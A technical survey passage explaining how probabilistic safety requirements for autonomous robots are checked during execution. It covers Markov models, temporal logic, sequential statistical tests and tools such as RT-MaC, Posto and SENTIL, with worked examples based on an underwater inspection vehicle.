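# Stochastic Runtime Verification of Autonomous Robots: Checking Probabilistic Requirements During Execution

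## Probabilistic requirements and what a robot can check while it runs

Runtime verification checks a system's execution against a precisely stated requirement, usually while the system is running. Many such requirements are plain rules, such as that a robot arm never leaves its cage or that a drone always obeys a recall order. Stochastic runtime verification checks requirements that contain a probability, and autonomous robots have many of these.

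In *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) simulate an underwater vehicle that inspects the chains anchoring floating wind turbines to the sea bed. The vehicle travels from chain to chain, collects data on their condition, and can use a high-pressure water jet to remove marine growth that hides a chain. A cleaning attempt may fail because visibility is poor and the water moves. The vehicle then tries again or goes on to the next chain. Very rarely, an attempt damages the chain or the vehicle, and the mission requires that the probability of such damage not exceed 5%.

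"Never cause damage" would be a simpler requirement, but it would be useless because every cleaning attempt carries some risk. A yes-or-no check would reject every plan that includes cleaning and could not distinguish careful plans from reckless ones. The risk comes from noisy sonar returns, wear on the jet, and currents at the next chain that nobody can forecast. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) adds that autonomy often relies on machine-learned components, whose mistakes are also best described by rates. Mavridou and colleagues collected 334 requirements from research papers, public repositories and industry to test an extension of FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured English into logic. One of these requirements, for an aircraft that takes off by itself, is that whenever an incursion occurs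 in take-off mode, the sensor system must detect it at the next time step with probability above 0.99.

### Traces, monitors and verdicts

The sonar's reading of the vehicle's distance from the chain can differ from the true distance. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a path, which is a sequence of the system's true states, from a trace, which is the finite sequence of observations received so far. Safety requirements concern the path, but a monitor checking them during the mission has only the trace.

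The monitor is the program that reads the trace and reports either a verdict or a risk estimate, which is the estimated probability that the robot will violate the requirement within a set horizon. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García et al., 2024), a set of guidelines for robots built on the Robot Operating System, distinguishes online monitoring, which runs during the mission, from offline monitoring, which analyzes recorded traces afterward. Only an online monitor can switch the robot into a recovery mode when something goes wrong.

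A verdict is "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided", and "undecided" is common. Suppose that the vehicle must stay at least two metres from the chain for the next ten seconds. Leaving sensor error aside, a single reading of 1.5 metres is enough for a verdict of "violated". After four seconds of safe readings, the verdict is still "undecided", because some continuations are safe and others are not. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, state that the monitor can reach a decision only when all possible continuations agree. A monitor can work around this limit by forecasting. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) separates retrospective monitors, which use only past measurements, from predictive ones, which also forecast how the system will behave. Of the two, only a predictive monitor can raise the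 alarm before the violation, while the vehicle can still back away from the chain.

### A Markov chain with three states

To assign probabilities to future events, most methods need a model of how the robot moves from one situation to the next. The simplest is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, and the probability of moving from each state to every state, including itself, in one step. The probabilities for each state add up to 1 and depend only on that state, not on what happened earlier.

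Here is a chain for one cleaning job, with invented numbers.

| From | to cleaning | to done | to damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| cleaning | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| done | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| damage | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.70, leaves the chain dirty with probability 0.28, in which case the vehicle tries again, and causes damage with probability 0.02. The requirement asks for the probability of ever reaching "damage" from "cleaning". Call it x. Damage happens either on the next attempt, with probability 0.02, or after a failed attempt that puts the vehicle back where it started, with probability 0.28 times x. So

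x = 0.02 + 0.28x,

which gives x = 0.02 / 0.72, or about 0.028. Computing such a reachability probability is the core of the whole business. As Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, explain, once engineers have written the robot as a Markov chain and the requirement as a formula, verification comes down to the chance of reaching states with a certain label, such as "unsafe" or "success". For a large chain a program solves one equation of this sort per state.

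A probabilistic requirement means little unless it specifies how much activity it covers. With a 2.8% probability of damage per dirty chain, the vehicle meets its 5% limit on a mission with one dirty chain. With two dirty chains and independent outcomes, the probability of damage is 1 − (1 − 0.028)², or about 5.5%, and the vehicle exceeds the limit. With six, the probability is nearly 16%.

In the chain above, the vehicle has no choices and retries until it succeeds or breaks something. A Markov decision process adds choices. In the state "cleaning", the vehicle might now either try or skip, and skipping always leads to "done". The probability of damage then depends on the rule, called a scheduler or policy, that determines which choice to make when. Always trying gives 2.8%, trying once and then skipping gives 2%, and skipping at once gives zero. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*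 (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) treats a Markov chain as the special case with exactly one available action in every state. The choices in that paper can also belong to the robot's surroundings. In one example, an airplane coming in to land watches a maintenance vehicle near the runway. Nobody has precise data on how such vehicles move, so the model represents their movements as choices, and the monitor assumes the worst case over all schedulers.

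Two variants are common in robotics. A continuous-time Markov chain uses rates, in events per unit of time, instead of probabilities per step; the study of the wind-farm vehicle uses one. An interval model uses ranges instead of single numbers. If engineers know only that an attempt causes damage with probability between 0.01 and 0.04, and the probability of a retry stays at 0.28, then x lies between 1.4% and 5.6%. The 5% limit falls inside that range, so the verdict is "undecided".

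### Two requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about time. It has short symbols for words such as "always", "eventually" and "within ten seconds", and its probabilistic versions add an operator P. The vehicle's damage requirement reads

P≤0.05 [F damage]

or, aloud, "the probability of eventually reaching damage is at most 0.05". F stands for "eventually": the thing after it holds now or at some later time. The other formula comes from Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, a paper on a monitoring tool of that name:

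P≥0.99 [G[0,10] (d ≥ d_min)]

Read aloud, the formula is "with probability at least 0.99, the distance d stays at or above the safe minimum for the next ten seconds". G stands for "always", and the small bracket after it limits "always" to the next ten seconds.

In both formulas, the part in the large brackets describes a single run, and any complete run makes it true or false. The P in front concerns the probability that this part is true, taken over all the runs the robot might have from this point. So no single run can refute such a formula. A vehicle may break a chain when its risk of doing so was only 1%, well within its limit, or come home undamaged when the risk was 30%. This is the main difficulty of checking probabilistic requirements in service, since a robot in service has one run at a time.

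The position of the P also matters, and plain English doesn't show it. Suppose a vehicle must surface with 90% reliability after a leak alarm, but the alarm sounds on one mission in a hundred and the vehicle never surfaces. The sentence "if the alarm sounds, the vehicle surfaces" is still true of the other 99 missions, because no alarm sounds on them. If the P is in front of the whole sentence, the vehicle passes even though it never responds to an alarm. Mavridou and colleagues call this vacuous satisfaction. Their version of FRET avoids it by attaching the probability only to the response, so the requirement becomes "if the alarm sounds, then with probability at least 0.9 the vehicle surfaces."

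### Robustness values

The distance requirement is about a measured quantity, so a verdict of only "true" or "false" loses information. A vehicle that stayed ten metres clear of the chain gets the same verdict as one that missed it by a hand's breadth. Signal temporal logic, the branch of temporal logic for measured signals, therefore also assigns each run a robustness value, the margin by which the signal satisfies or violates the formula.

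Let the safe minimum be 2 metres and let the sonar report the distance every two seconds.

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Margin over 2 m | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

An "always" requirement must hold at every moment, so its robustness value is the smallest margin, here +0.6. If the reading at six seconds had been 1.7 metres, the value would have been −0.3 and the run would have violated the requirement. An "eventually" requirement needs to hold at only one moment, so its value is the largest margin. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that there are several definitions of robustness and that this one, built from maxima and minima, is the most common in testing and monitoring. Under this definition, a value of exactly zero is inconclusive.

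The table is incomplete during the run. After four seconds the smallest margin so far is 1.2, so the final value cannot exceed 1.2 but may be much lower. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) identifies the main technical problem of online monitoring as defining what a formula means over a partial signal. Its algorithm computes an interval of possible values rather than the single number a finished signal would have.

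A robustness value is measured in the signal's unit, such as metres, and is not a probability. A margin of +0.6 may be ample in still water but worryingly small in a swell. To convert the value to a probability, a monitor needs a model of how the readings, or the future, could vary. Quansah and Bonnah fit a noise model to past pairs of true and measured values. SENTIL then generates many candidate signals around each new reading, computes the robustness value of each, and uses the share of positive values to estimate the probability that the requirement holds.

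### What verification before deployment delivers

Engineers can do much of this before the robot enters the water. Probabilistic model checking uses a Markov model to compute the probability or expected cost named in a requirement, as the hand calculation above did, but it can handle much larger models. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had more than ten billion states. They say robots need stochastic models because people and unknown obstacles make the surroundings uncertain and because sensors and actuators are unreliable.

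When exact computation is impractical, statistical model checking simulates many runs and estimates the probability from the fraction that satisfy the formula. One standard bound, which Quansah and Bonnah use, requires at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs for the estimate to lie within ε of the true probability with probability at least 1 − δ. An estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 missions, which a computer can readily simulate but a real vehicle could not feasibly run.

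Either way, the answer is only about the model. Zhao, Robu and colleagues regard this as a weakness of nearly all formal verification, and a worse one for robots, because their surroundings change in ways the modeller did not expect. In the three-state Markov chain, suppose the growth on the real chains is tougher than on the trial ones, so that an attempt succeeds with probability 0.30 and needs a retry with probability 0.68. The risk of damage per attempt is still 0.02, but the vehicle now makes more attempts. As a result, x rises to 0.02 / 0.32, about 6.3%, and the mission exceeds the limit even though it passed its check on shore.

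Simulation has the same problem. Caldas and colleagues report that simulators do not reproduce real conditions faithfully enough and that developers prefer experiments with the actual robot. They also call design-time guarantees of correct behaviour impractical or even impossible. That seems too strong, since a model checker does provide a guarantee if the model is accurate, but it is fair to warn that the guarantee may not hold otherwise. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argued from the limits of testing and simulation that autonomous robots need more formal verification, which is nearly the opposite conclusion. The two positions are compatible if some of that verification happens while the robot is in use.

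Even with a perfect model, verification before deployment may not establish whether a particular run will be safe. Lindemann and colleagues point out that a system certified as safe with probability 0.99 may still produce one of the unsafe runs that make up the other 0.01. In one of their illustrations, the system has a 0.5 probability of satisfying its requirement before the start, which gives no indication of how a run will turn out. After the first 100 time steps, a predictor can predict with much more confidence whether that particular run will satisfy the requirement. However, runtime checks cover only the executions that actually occur, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* describes runtime monitoring as accepting weaker guarantees in order to handle larger systems.

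### Four things the number may mean

Suppose the monitor on the underwater vehicle shows a probability of 0.04. The operator needs to know what it is the probability of before she can compare it with the 5% limit. Researchers use at least four quantities, with a different approach for each.

The probability in a requirement may be a long-run frequency, such as 4% of all missions in service ending in damage. A monitor can check this by counting outcomes and applying a statistical test to the count. RT-MaC, an early tool of this kind, sets up hypotheses from the requirement and, according to *PSTMonitor* (2022), decides once it has observed enough to accept or reject them. The frequency describes the vehicle under the conditions in which its record was gathered, and gives no information specific to the chain in front of the vehicle now.

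A different monitor might use a Markov model to compute the probability of damage during the rest of this mission, starting from the present state. In the three-state example, this probability is 5.5% with two dirty chains ahead and 2.8% once the first is clean, although nothing about the vehicle has changed. This monitor re-checks a model that the robot updates during operation. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues assume that the robot's state is observable and treat only the transition rates as uncertain.

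Often the robot cannot observe the state directly. In an example from Junges and colleagues, a landing airplane's camera system sometimes misreports the position of a vehicle near the runway, so the monitor has to infer the current danger from a sequence of imperfect reports. It computes a belief, which is a probability distribution over the system's possible states given the trace. If the belief assigns 0.9 to "vehicle clear", where the risk of collision is 0.01, and 0.1 to "vehicle crossing", where it is 0.31, the current risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.04. The monitor raises an alarm when this estimate passes a threshold. Skurka and colleagues stress that choosing the threshold means balancing false alarms against missed dangers.

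Finally, 0.04 may be the error rate of a prediction. The monitor forecasts that the vehicle will keep its distance, attaches a margin to the forecast, and guarantees that forecasts of this kind hold in at least 96% of cases. Conformal prediction sets the margin from the predictor's errors on a calibration set, a collection of recorded runs that were not used to train the predictor. The 96%, called the coverage, is an average over many repetitions, each with new calibration runs and a new mission. Lindemann and colleagues state that the guarantee is marginal and not conditional, which means that it need not hold for the particular situation the robot is in. For example, if three missions in four take place in calm water, where the forecast fails 1% of the time, and the fourth in a strong current, where it fails 13% of the time, the average error rate is 4%. The guarantee holds, but an operator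 who relies on it in the strong current underestimates the error rate by a factor of more than three.

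## Counting outcomes: statistical tests on the robot's record

When a requirement limits how often something may go wrong, the most direct check is to count how often it does. Suppose the underwater vehicle must find each new chain on its sonar within ten seconds of arriving, and may miss this deadline on at most 5% of arrivals. A monitor for this requirement needs only a clock and two counters. It doesn't need a Markov chain or a theory of why the sonar fails, so a wrong model cannot affect its verdict. The count also includes faults that no engineer foresaw and mistakes by machine-learned components, which are hard to model. *Statistics and runtime verification* adds that statistics make requirements on performance and reliability easy to state, and that it is often better to watch for signs of a coming failure than to wait for it.

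The raw count can mislead, though. If the vehicle misses two of its first 20 deadlines, the observed miss rate is 10%, but a vehicle whose true miss rate is exactly 5% will miss two or more out of 20 about a quarter of the time. The monitor therefore needs a statistical test to distinguish a faulty sonar from chance.

### Cutting one run into trials

In *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, Younes and Simmons applied such tests to simulated runs of a model. A working robot has only one run at a time, so a monitor has to take its trials from that run.

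Sammapun, Lee and Sokolsky (2005), in *RT-MaC*, did this for systems that repeat themselves, such as schedulers and network protocols. The engineer names an event that opens a trial and an outcome to look for. For a computing task with a deadline, each start opens a trial, which succeeds if the task finishes within 80 time units. Their 2007 follow-up, *Statistical Runtime Checking of Probabilistic Properties*, gives the general form, which checks whether the probability that B follows, given that A has happened, lies in the required range. The monitor divides the number of A's that B followed by the total number of A's. For the underwater vehicle, A is "arrives at a chain" and B is "finds it on sonar within ten seconds".

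The monitor then computes a z-score, which measures how far the observed rate lies from the limit, in units of the variation that chance alone would produce. With limit p₀ and observed rate p̂ after n trials, one common version is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Lee, Sammapun and Sokolsky (2006), from the same group, use a railroad crossing as an example in their tutorial in *Run-time verification*. At most 20% of trains may take longer than 100 seconds to clear the crossing, and the monitor has recorded 12 slow trains out of 45, or 26.7%. They report a z of 2.05, above the chosen threshold of 1.96, so the monitor raises an alarm. But their formula gives 1.12 for these numbers, which should not trigger an alarm. If the share of slow trains stayed the same, z would pass 1.96 only after about 140 crossings.

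After each trial, RT-MaC reports that the requirement is satisfied, that it is violated, or that more trials are needed. A z-score near zero can mean either that the true rate is close to the limit or that there are too few data. To distinguish these cases, RT-MaC computes a minimum number of trials, z²p₀(1 − p₀)/d², where d is the largest difference from the limit that the user is willing to ignore and z is now set by the desired confidence. With a 5% limit, a margin of two percentage points and 95% confidence, the minimum is 457 arrivals. If the score is still between its thresholds after that many, RT-MaC treats the requirement as satisfied. If the program stops early, RT-MaC reports its best answer and the probability that this answer is wrong.

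The experiments in the 2005 paper measure only how much time monitoring takes. A message from the checker to the monitored program and back took 80.5 milliseconds on one machine and up to 244 when the parts ran on three machines. Monitoring lengthened the program's running time by 0.5% to 1.5%. Sammapun and her colleagues did not test how often the verdicts were right, and the programs they monitored were not robot programs.

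### Wald's test, one trial at a time

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, a better way to decide during a stream of trials. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, an unacceptable one, and the probability of error to tolerate in each direction. For the sonar, let the acceptable rate be 5%, the unacceptable rate 10%, and both error probabilities 5%. If the true rate lies between 5% and 10%, the user accepts either verdict. This gap is called the indifference region. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains that the gap is needed because no test can keep both error probabilities low when there is a single threshold and the true rate is exactly on it.

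The monitor starts with a score of zero. After each arrival, it divides the probability of the outcome at a 10% failure rate by its probability at a 5% failure rate, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score.

- A failure adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693.
- A success adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054.
- The limits are ± ln(0.95/0.05) = ± 2.944.

The monitor accepts the sonar when the log-likelihood ratio is at or below −2.944, rejects it when the ratio is at or above +2.944, and otherwise waits for the next arrival. So 55 straight successes are enough to accept the sonar, and five straight failures to reject it. A failure weighs as much as nearly 13 successes because successes are common at both rates and so are weak evidence for either.

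| Next outcomes | Arrivals so far | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 successes | 20 | −1.08 | undecided |
| 1 failure | 21 | −0.39 | undecided |
| 15 successes | 36 | −1.20 | undecided |
| 1 failure | 37 | −0.51 | undecided |
| 46 successes | 83 | −2.99 | accept |

Because of the two failures, the vehicle needed 28 extra arrivals. A worse sonar whose sixth failure came on the 28th arrival would have a score of +2.97 at that point, and the monitor would reject it.

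*Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) names two advantages of sequential tests: they do not have to estimate the actual probability, and they finish quickly in easy cases. By Wald's approximations, the sonar test takes about 160 arrivals on average if the true failure rate is 5% and about 130 if it is 10%, but only a little over 60 if it is 1% and a little over 30 if it is 20%. A test with a fixed number of trials would need about 290 in every case.

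The actual error rates also stay close to the chosen ones when the trials meet the test's assumptions. Quansah and Bonnah checked their implementation on 5,000 sets of artificial data. The test had to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 50%, with both error probabilities set at 5%, and they measured error rates of 4.8% and 4.9%.

*Monitoring probabilistic properties* (Grunske and Zhang, 2009) presents ProMo, a monitor based on sequential testing. Grunske and Zhang see the main problem as the lack of a yes-or-no condition for accepting a probabilistic requirement. They tried ProMo on an example system that provides medical assistance in remote areas.

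A test like this is most useful for robots when a model made on shore turns out to be wrong. In the earlier example of tough marine growth, the chance that a cleaning attempt succeeds fell from 0.70 to 0.30, and the vehicle's risk of damage rose above its limit although the check on its model still passed. With those two rates as the hypotheses and 5% error rates, each unsuccessful attempt adds 0.847 to the test statistic and each success subtracts the same amount. The monitor needs no information about marine growth and raises an alarm once unsuccessful attempts outnumber successes by four, which takes about nine attempts on average.

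Counting the damage itself would take far longer. An even simpler test accepts a system only after an unbroken run of successes, and *Approximate probabilistic verification of hybrid systems* (2014) computes how long the run must be. With a 1% chance of error, it takes 459 successes to rule out a failure rate above 1% and 4,603 to rule out one above 0.1%. Counting therefore works much better for frequent failures that do little harm, such as a late sonar fix, than for a broken chain, which may never have happened.

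### When the record misleads

Wald's test assumes that the trials are independent. If they are, and the true failure rate is 5%, the probability of five failures in a row is about one in three million, so it is reasonable to reject the vehicle. But a patch of murky water could blind the sonar at five neighbouring chains, and the monitor would then reject a vehicle whose failure rate over the season is well within the limit.

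Sammapun and her colleagues ran into a related problem with requirements on lasting conditions, such as a car's speed staying below 50 miles per hour. RT-MaC allowed these in 2005, but the 2007 version restricts probabilistic requirements to events. Suppose a condition fails 22% of the time and the limit is 20%. The z-score is 0.5 with 100 readings and 5 with 10,000 readings of the same drive. The score rises, although the drive is no worse, because the monitor counts nearly identical moments as new evidence. Taking more readings does not increase the number of events such as "arrives at a chain", although these events may still depend on one another.

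One way to handle dependence between trials is to make each trial larger, for example by counting one per mission instead of one per chain. If conditions make chains fail or succeed in groups of five, 300 arrivals provide only about as much evidence as 60 independent trials, and a valid test takes five times as long. Another way is to model the dependence. The monitor in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) does this, basing its verdict on the Markov chain most likely to have produced the trace and its confidence on a likelihood ratio. This works, but it loses the main advantage of counting, which is that it needs no model.

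Monitoring a robot indefinitely also makes false alarms more likely. A fixed threshold for the z-score keeps its promised error rate only if the monitor checks the data once, but RT-MaC checks after every trial, so the score has many opportunities to cross the threshold by chance. Wald's limits allow a check after every trial, but only until the first verdict. A robot that keeps working needs a new test after each acceptance, and each test of a sonar with a 5% failure rate has a 5% chance of a false alarm. After 20 tests, or about 3,200 arrivals, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

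The monitor can use a stricter limit. Cutting the false-alarm probability to 0.1% per test lowers the total for 20 tests to 2%, but raises the average time to detect a 10% failure rate from about 130 arrivals to about 310. Companies that run experiments on their websites have the same problem because their staff watch the results continuously, so statisticians have designed tests for continuous checking. *YEAST* (2024) is a recent one that allows any number of interim checks and has no tuning parameters. It was designed for online experiments but seems well suited to a robot's monitor.

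A long good record can also hide a new fault. Suppose the vehicle has missed 20 deadlines in 1,000 arrivals when a damaged cable raises the miss rate to 30%. After 50 more arrivals and 15 more misses, the overall rate is still only 3.3%. Sammapun and her colleagues therefore count within a sliding window of the most recent trials. In this example, a window of 50 arrivals would give a rate of 30%. Lee and colleagues describe a simulated swarm of small aircraft whose monitor counts moments when neighbours are at the wrong distance, averages the counts over three windows, and raises an alarm if the average jumps by more than 15%. The monitor then broadcasts a command to regroup. This rule contains no statistical test, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

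Windows also make small changes hard to detect. With 50 arrivals and a 5% limit, z passes 1.96 only at the sixth miss, a rate of 12%, so a rise from 4% to 8% would go unnoticed in most windows. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) replaces the sharp cutoff with weights that shrink with age, so that a robot helping someone dress can respond when the person's behaviour changes. If the weight shrinks by a factor of 1.1 per trial, an observation ten trials old counts for 39% of a new one. The whole record then carries no more information than about 21 equally weighted trials, which is too few to check a 5% limit with any confidence. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) mentions another option, a Bayesian detector that looks for the point where the rate changed. With such a detector,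 a monitor can keep its full record while conditions are stable and drop the old part only when there is evidence of a change.

The test is still slow when the true failure rate is near the threshold. If the sonar's true failure rate is about 7%, the average wait for a verdict grows to about 230 arrivals, and the test may reach either verdict. Distinguishing rates that are closer together takes much longer. Telling 5% from 6% takes about 2,800 arrivals on average, even when the true rate is 5%. When the true probability is close to the threshold, every test risks a wrong conclusion, no conclusion, or a very long wait. *Hypothesis testing for statistical model checking*, by Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, sorts tests by which of these they risk. For a robot, no conclusion is probably the best of the three, provided that someone has decided beforehand what the robot should do when its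 monitor has no verdict.

### A Bayesian test on a finished run

Few robots repeat one action thousands of times under steady conditions, so some recent tools count runs that a computer generates from the robot's data. In 2025, Ghosh and André proposed a test of this kind in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems* for a system that has finished its run and left an incomplete log. The log has no record of most time steps, and it gives ranges instead of exact values for the rest because the sensors are noisy. The test assesses whether the system broke a safety rule in the gaps.

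Their tool, Posto, starts a simulator at a random point within the first record and adds random disturbances at each step. It keeps only trajectories that pass through every record in the log. If a kept trajectory is unsafe, Posto stops and reports the system as unsafe, with that trajectory as the counterexample. If K kept trajectories in a row are safe, it reports the system as probabilistically safe.

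The number K comes from a Bayesian calculation. Let q be the unknown probability that a trajectory matching the log is safe, and treat all values of q as equally likely at the start. After K safe trajectories, the odds that q is at least some required level c are

(1 − c^(K+1)) / c^(K+1) to 1.

Ghosh and André require odds of 100,000 to 1, which takes 23 trajectories for c = 0.6, 110 for c = 0.9, and 1,146 for c = 0.99. They call c the "confidence", which is a little misleading because c is the share of matching trajectories that must be safe, while the confidence in that claim comes from the odds.

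They tried Posto on simulated logs from a jet engine model, an oscillator, and an underpowered car that a neural network drives up a hill. Every analysis finished within 250 seconds on a laptop. In the jet engine tests, the analysis took longer when the log was more complete. With records at 3% of the time steps, 31% of Posto's random trajectories matched the log and the analysis took 17 seconds. With records at 11% of the steps, only 2.7% matched and it took 226 seconds. Posto found no counterexample with c at 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, but found one at 0.99.

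An unsafe trajectory that fits the log shows only that a violation could have occurred, so Ghosh and André claim too much when they describe a counterexample as a real execution of the system. In one jet engine comparison, doubling the uncertainty of the records changed the verdict from safe to unsafe. The method needs no formal model in the sense that nobody has to write equations for a verification tool, but it does need a simulator with realistic disturbances. If the simulator is wrong, the trajectories the test counts will be wrong too. The test also runs after the mission, so it can help investigators explain a crash but comes too late to prevent it.

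### SENTIL and the probability it computes

SENTIL, which Quansah and Bonnah released in May 2026, counts outcomes during the mission, using candidate signals that it generates around each new reading. The candidates come from its noise model. To build this model, SENTIL computes the error in each past measurement, as a difference if the noise adds to the signal or as a ratio if the noise scales with it. It then either fits a standard curve or a mixture of bell curves to the errors, or draws at random from the past errors themselves. If the sonar reads 2.3 metres, the minimum is 2 metres, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, about 93% of the candidates will be above the minimum.

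SENTIL places a confidence interval around this share, by default the Wilson interval. If 94 of 100 candidates satisfy the formula, the 95% interval runs from 87.5% to 97.2%. A requirement of 99% lies well above it, so the monitor can report a violation. Quansah and Bonnah state that these intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, but one of their tables, for 100 samples, shows coverage between 93.6% and 96.7%. In the same table, the coverage of an exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, never fell below 95.6%, and they recommend it for safety-critical use.

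The earlier bound on the number of samples shows why speed matters. An error of one percentage point is too large for checking a 99% requirement, because a robot with an estimate of 98.5% could either meet or violate it. Reducing the error to half a point at 95% confidence takes 73,778 samples, four times as many as for one point. Wilson's interval often needs fewer, but its width depends on the data, so the user cannot know the number in advance.

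Plain sampling fails for very rare events. If a collision has a probability of one in ten million, a computer must simulate ten million runs to see one on average. SENTIL instead uses splitting, which sets a series of levels that lead toward the collision, such as smaller and smaller distances. It copies the simulated runs that reach a level, discards the others, and continues from the copies. The final probability is the product of the shares that passed each level, so seven levels with a 10% share each give one in ten million. Quansah and Bonnah report 8.3 seconds for a collision probability of this size, against 4,200 seconds for plain sampling. But they also say the lowest probability the program resolved is about two in a million, which is 20 times higher, and they do not explain the difference.

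A more important gap is that the published algorithm computes a probability only for the present moment. Its sampling step uses only the noise model and the latest reading, and does not project the vehicle's motion forward in time. In the sonar example, 93% is the probability that the vehicle is far enough from the chain now. It does not include the chance that a current pushes the vehicle closer in the next ten seconds, which is the period covered by Quansah and Bonnah's main example requirement.

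In their test with a simulated self-driving car, for example, SENTIL put the probability of avoiding a collision over the next ten seconds at 94% at one congested intersection, below the required 99%, because of uncertainty about where pedestrians would walk. The car slowed down, and the probability recovered within 1.8 seconds. A model of sensor noise cannot produce the 94% figure, so someone must have supplied a forecast of the pedestrians' movements. Quansah and Bonnah do not say where that forecast came from or how accurate it was, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

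SENTIL is fast, although the speed claims in the paper's text do not always match its tables. The paper compares SENTIL with RTAMT and Breach, two monitors for signal temporal logic, and with UPPAAL-SMC, a statistical model checker.

| Compared with | Claim in the text | Figures in the tables |
|---|---|---|
| RTAMT, regularly sampled signals | 14 to 31 times faster | 29 to 73 times faster |
| RTAMT and Breach, continuous time | up to 380 times faster than RTAMT | 383 times faster than RTAMT in Python, 6 times faster than Breach |
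| UPPAAL-SMC | 150 to 3,000 times faster, with one exception | 154 and 2,945 times faster on a graphics processor, 25 and 32 times on an ordinary one; slower on a queueing model |

UPPAAL-SMC did not finish two other problems within three hours. The overall speedup is given as 10 to 1,000 times in the abstract and 10 to 10,000 times in the conclusion, but the largest ratio in the tables is 2,945. Much of the advantage over UPPAAL-SMC comes from an expensive graphics processor that few robots carry.

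A road test is better evidence that the tool can run on a robot. Quansah and Bonnah put SENTIL on a $55 Raspberry Pi computer in an autonomous vehicle and drove it for two hours over 87 kilometres. SENTIL checked 60 formulas 85 times per second. The slowest of 612,000 cycles took 11.09 milliseconds, just inside the limit of 11.76. SENTIL reported 23 violations. Three were drops in the probability of avoiding a collision while the vehicle merged into dense traffic. Quansah and Bonnah do not report how many of the 23 were real.

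## Re-checking a model that is updated while the robot works

A Markov model connects smaller events that the vehicle has already observed, such as failed cleaning attempts, to the probability of damage. It can therefore help check the vehicle's 5% damage limit before any damage has happened, when counting outcomes cannot show whether the limit is met. Engineers usually check such a model only before deployment, but the robot can also keep it on board, update the model's parameters from new observations, and run the model checker again during the mission.

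In the earlier example of tough marine growth, a counting monitor can detect the extra failed attempts but cannot calculate the resulting risk of damage. A vehicle that carries the three-state model can update the probability of a retry and calculate that its risk of damage at each dirty chain is now above 5%.

### From web services to underwater vehicles

The idea of re-checking an updated model comes from software that must keep running while the services it depends on change. In *Model Evolution by Run-Time Parameter Adaptation* (2009), Epifani, Ghezzi and colleagues modelled a combination of web services as a Markov chain and updated its parameters while the program ran. The program could detect or predict a requirement violation by analyzing the updated model. They tested this in numerical simulations.

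Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, argue that self-adaptive software in general should be verified while it runs. Before release, an engineer proves that a design meets its requirements under certain assumptions about the environment. If the environment changes, the proof no longer applies, even if the program is unchanged. A system that has to run continuously can't be taken offline for redesign, so it should monitor the assumptions and repeat the proof itself.

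Their example is a medical service that analyzes patients' data. After 12% of successful analyses it must send an alarm, and the probability that an analysis leads to a failed alarm must not exceed 0.5%. If the alarm service fails with probability x and the analysis service with probability y, this probability is

P = (1 − y) × 0.12 × x.

With x at 4% and y at 0.15%, P is 0.48%, just inside the limit. If x rises to 4.2%, P is 0.503%, and the program should switch to another alarm provider.

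Patients can also trigger alarms themselves, and when those alarms fail, the estimate of x rises too. The program may therefore find that it violates the requirement before any alarm that follows an analysis has failed. Calinescu and colleagues call this predicting a violation rather than detecting one. A monitor that counted only analyses followed by failed alarms would give no such warning.

They also write that these checks give "irrefutable proof" that the adapted software meets its requirements. The proof holds for the updated model, but that model contains estimates. To estimate a failure rate of about 4% to within 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, the program would need to observe about 37,000 alarms. With fewer, its conclusions about the real service may be wrong.

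Robots have another reason to do this work themselves. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) points out that underwater vehicles cannot stay in contact with their operators during a mission. Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks were the first to apply the method to such vehicles, in *Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification Using Caching, Lookahead and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration*. Their vehicle measures a property of the water, such as its salinity, with several interchangeable sensors, and it can change its speed and turn each sensor on or off. For every ten metres it travels, the expected number of sufficiently accurate measurements should be at least 20, and the expected energy use of the sensors should be at most 120 joules.

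Every five seconds, the vehicle goes through a loop:

1. It observes how often each active sensor delivers a measurement.
2. It estimates each sensor's current rate from these observations.
3. It puts the rates into a continuous-time Markov chain with seven states per sensor.
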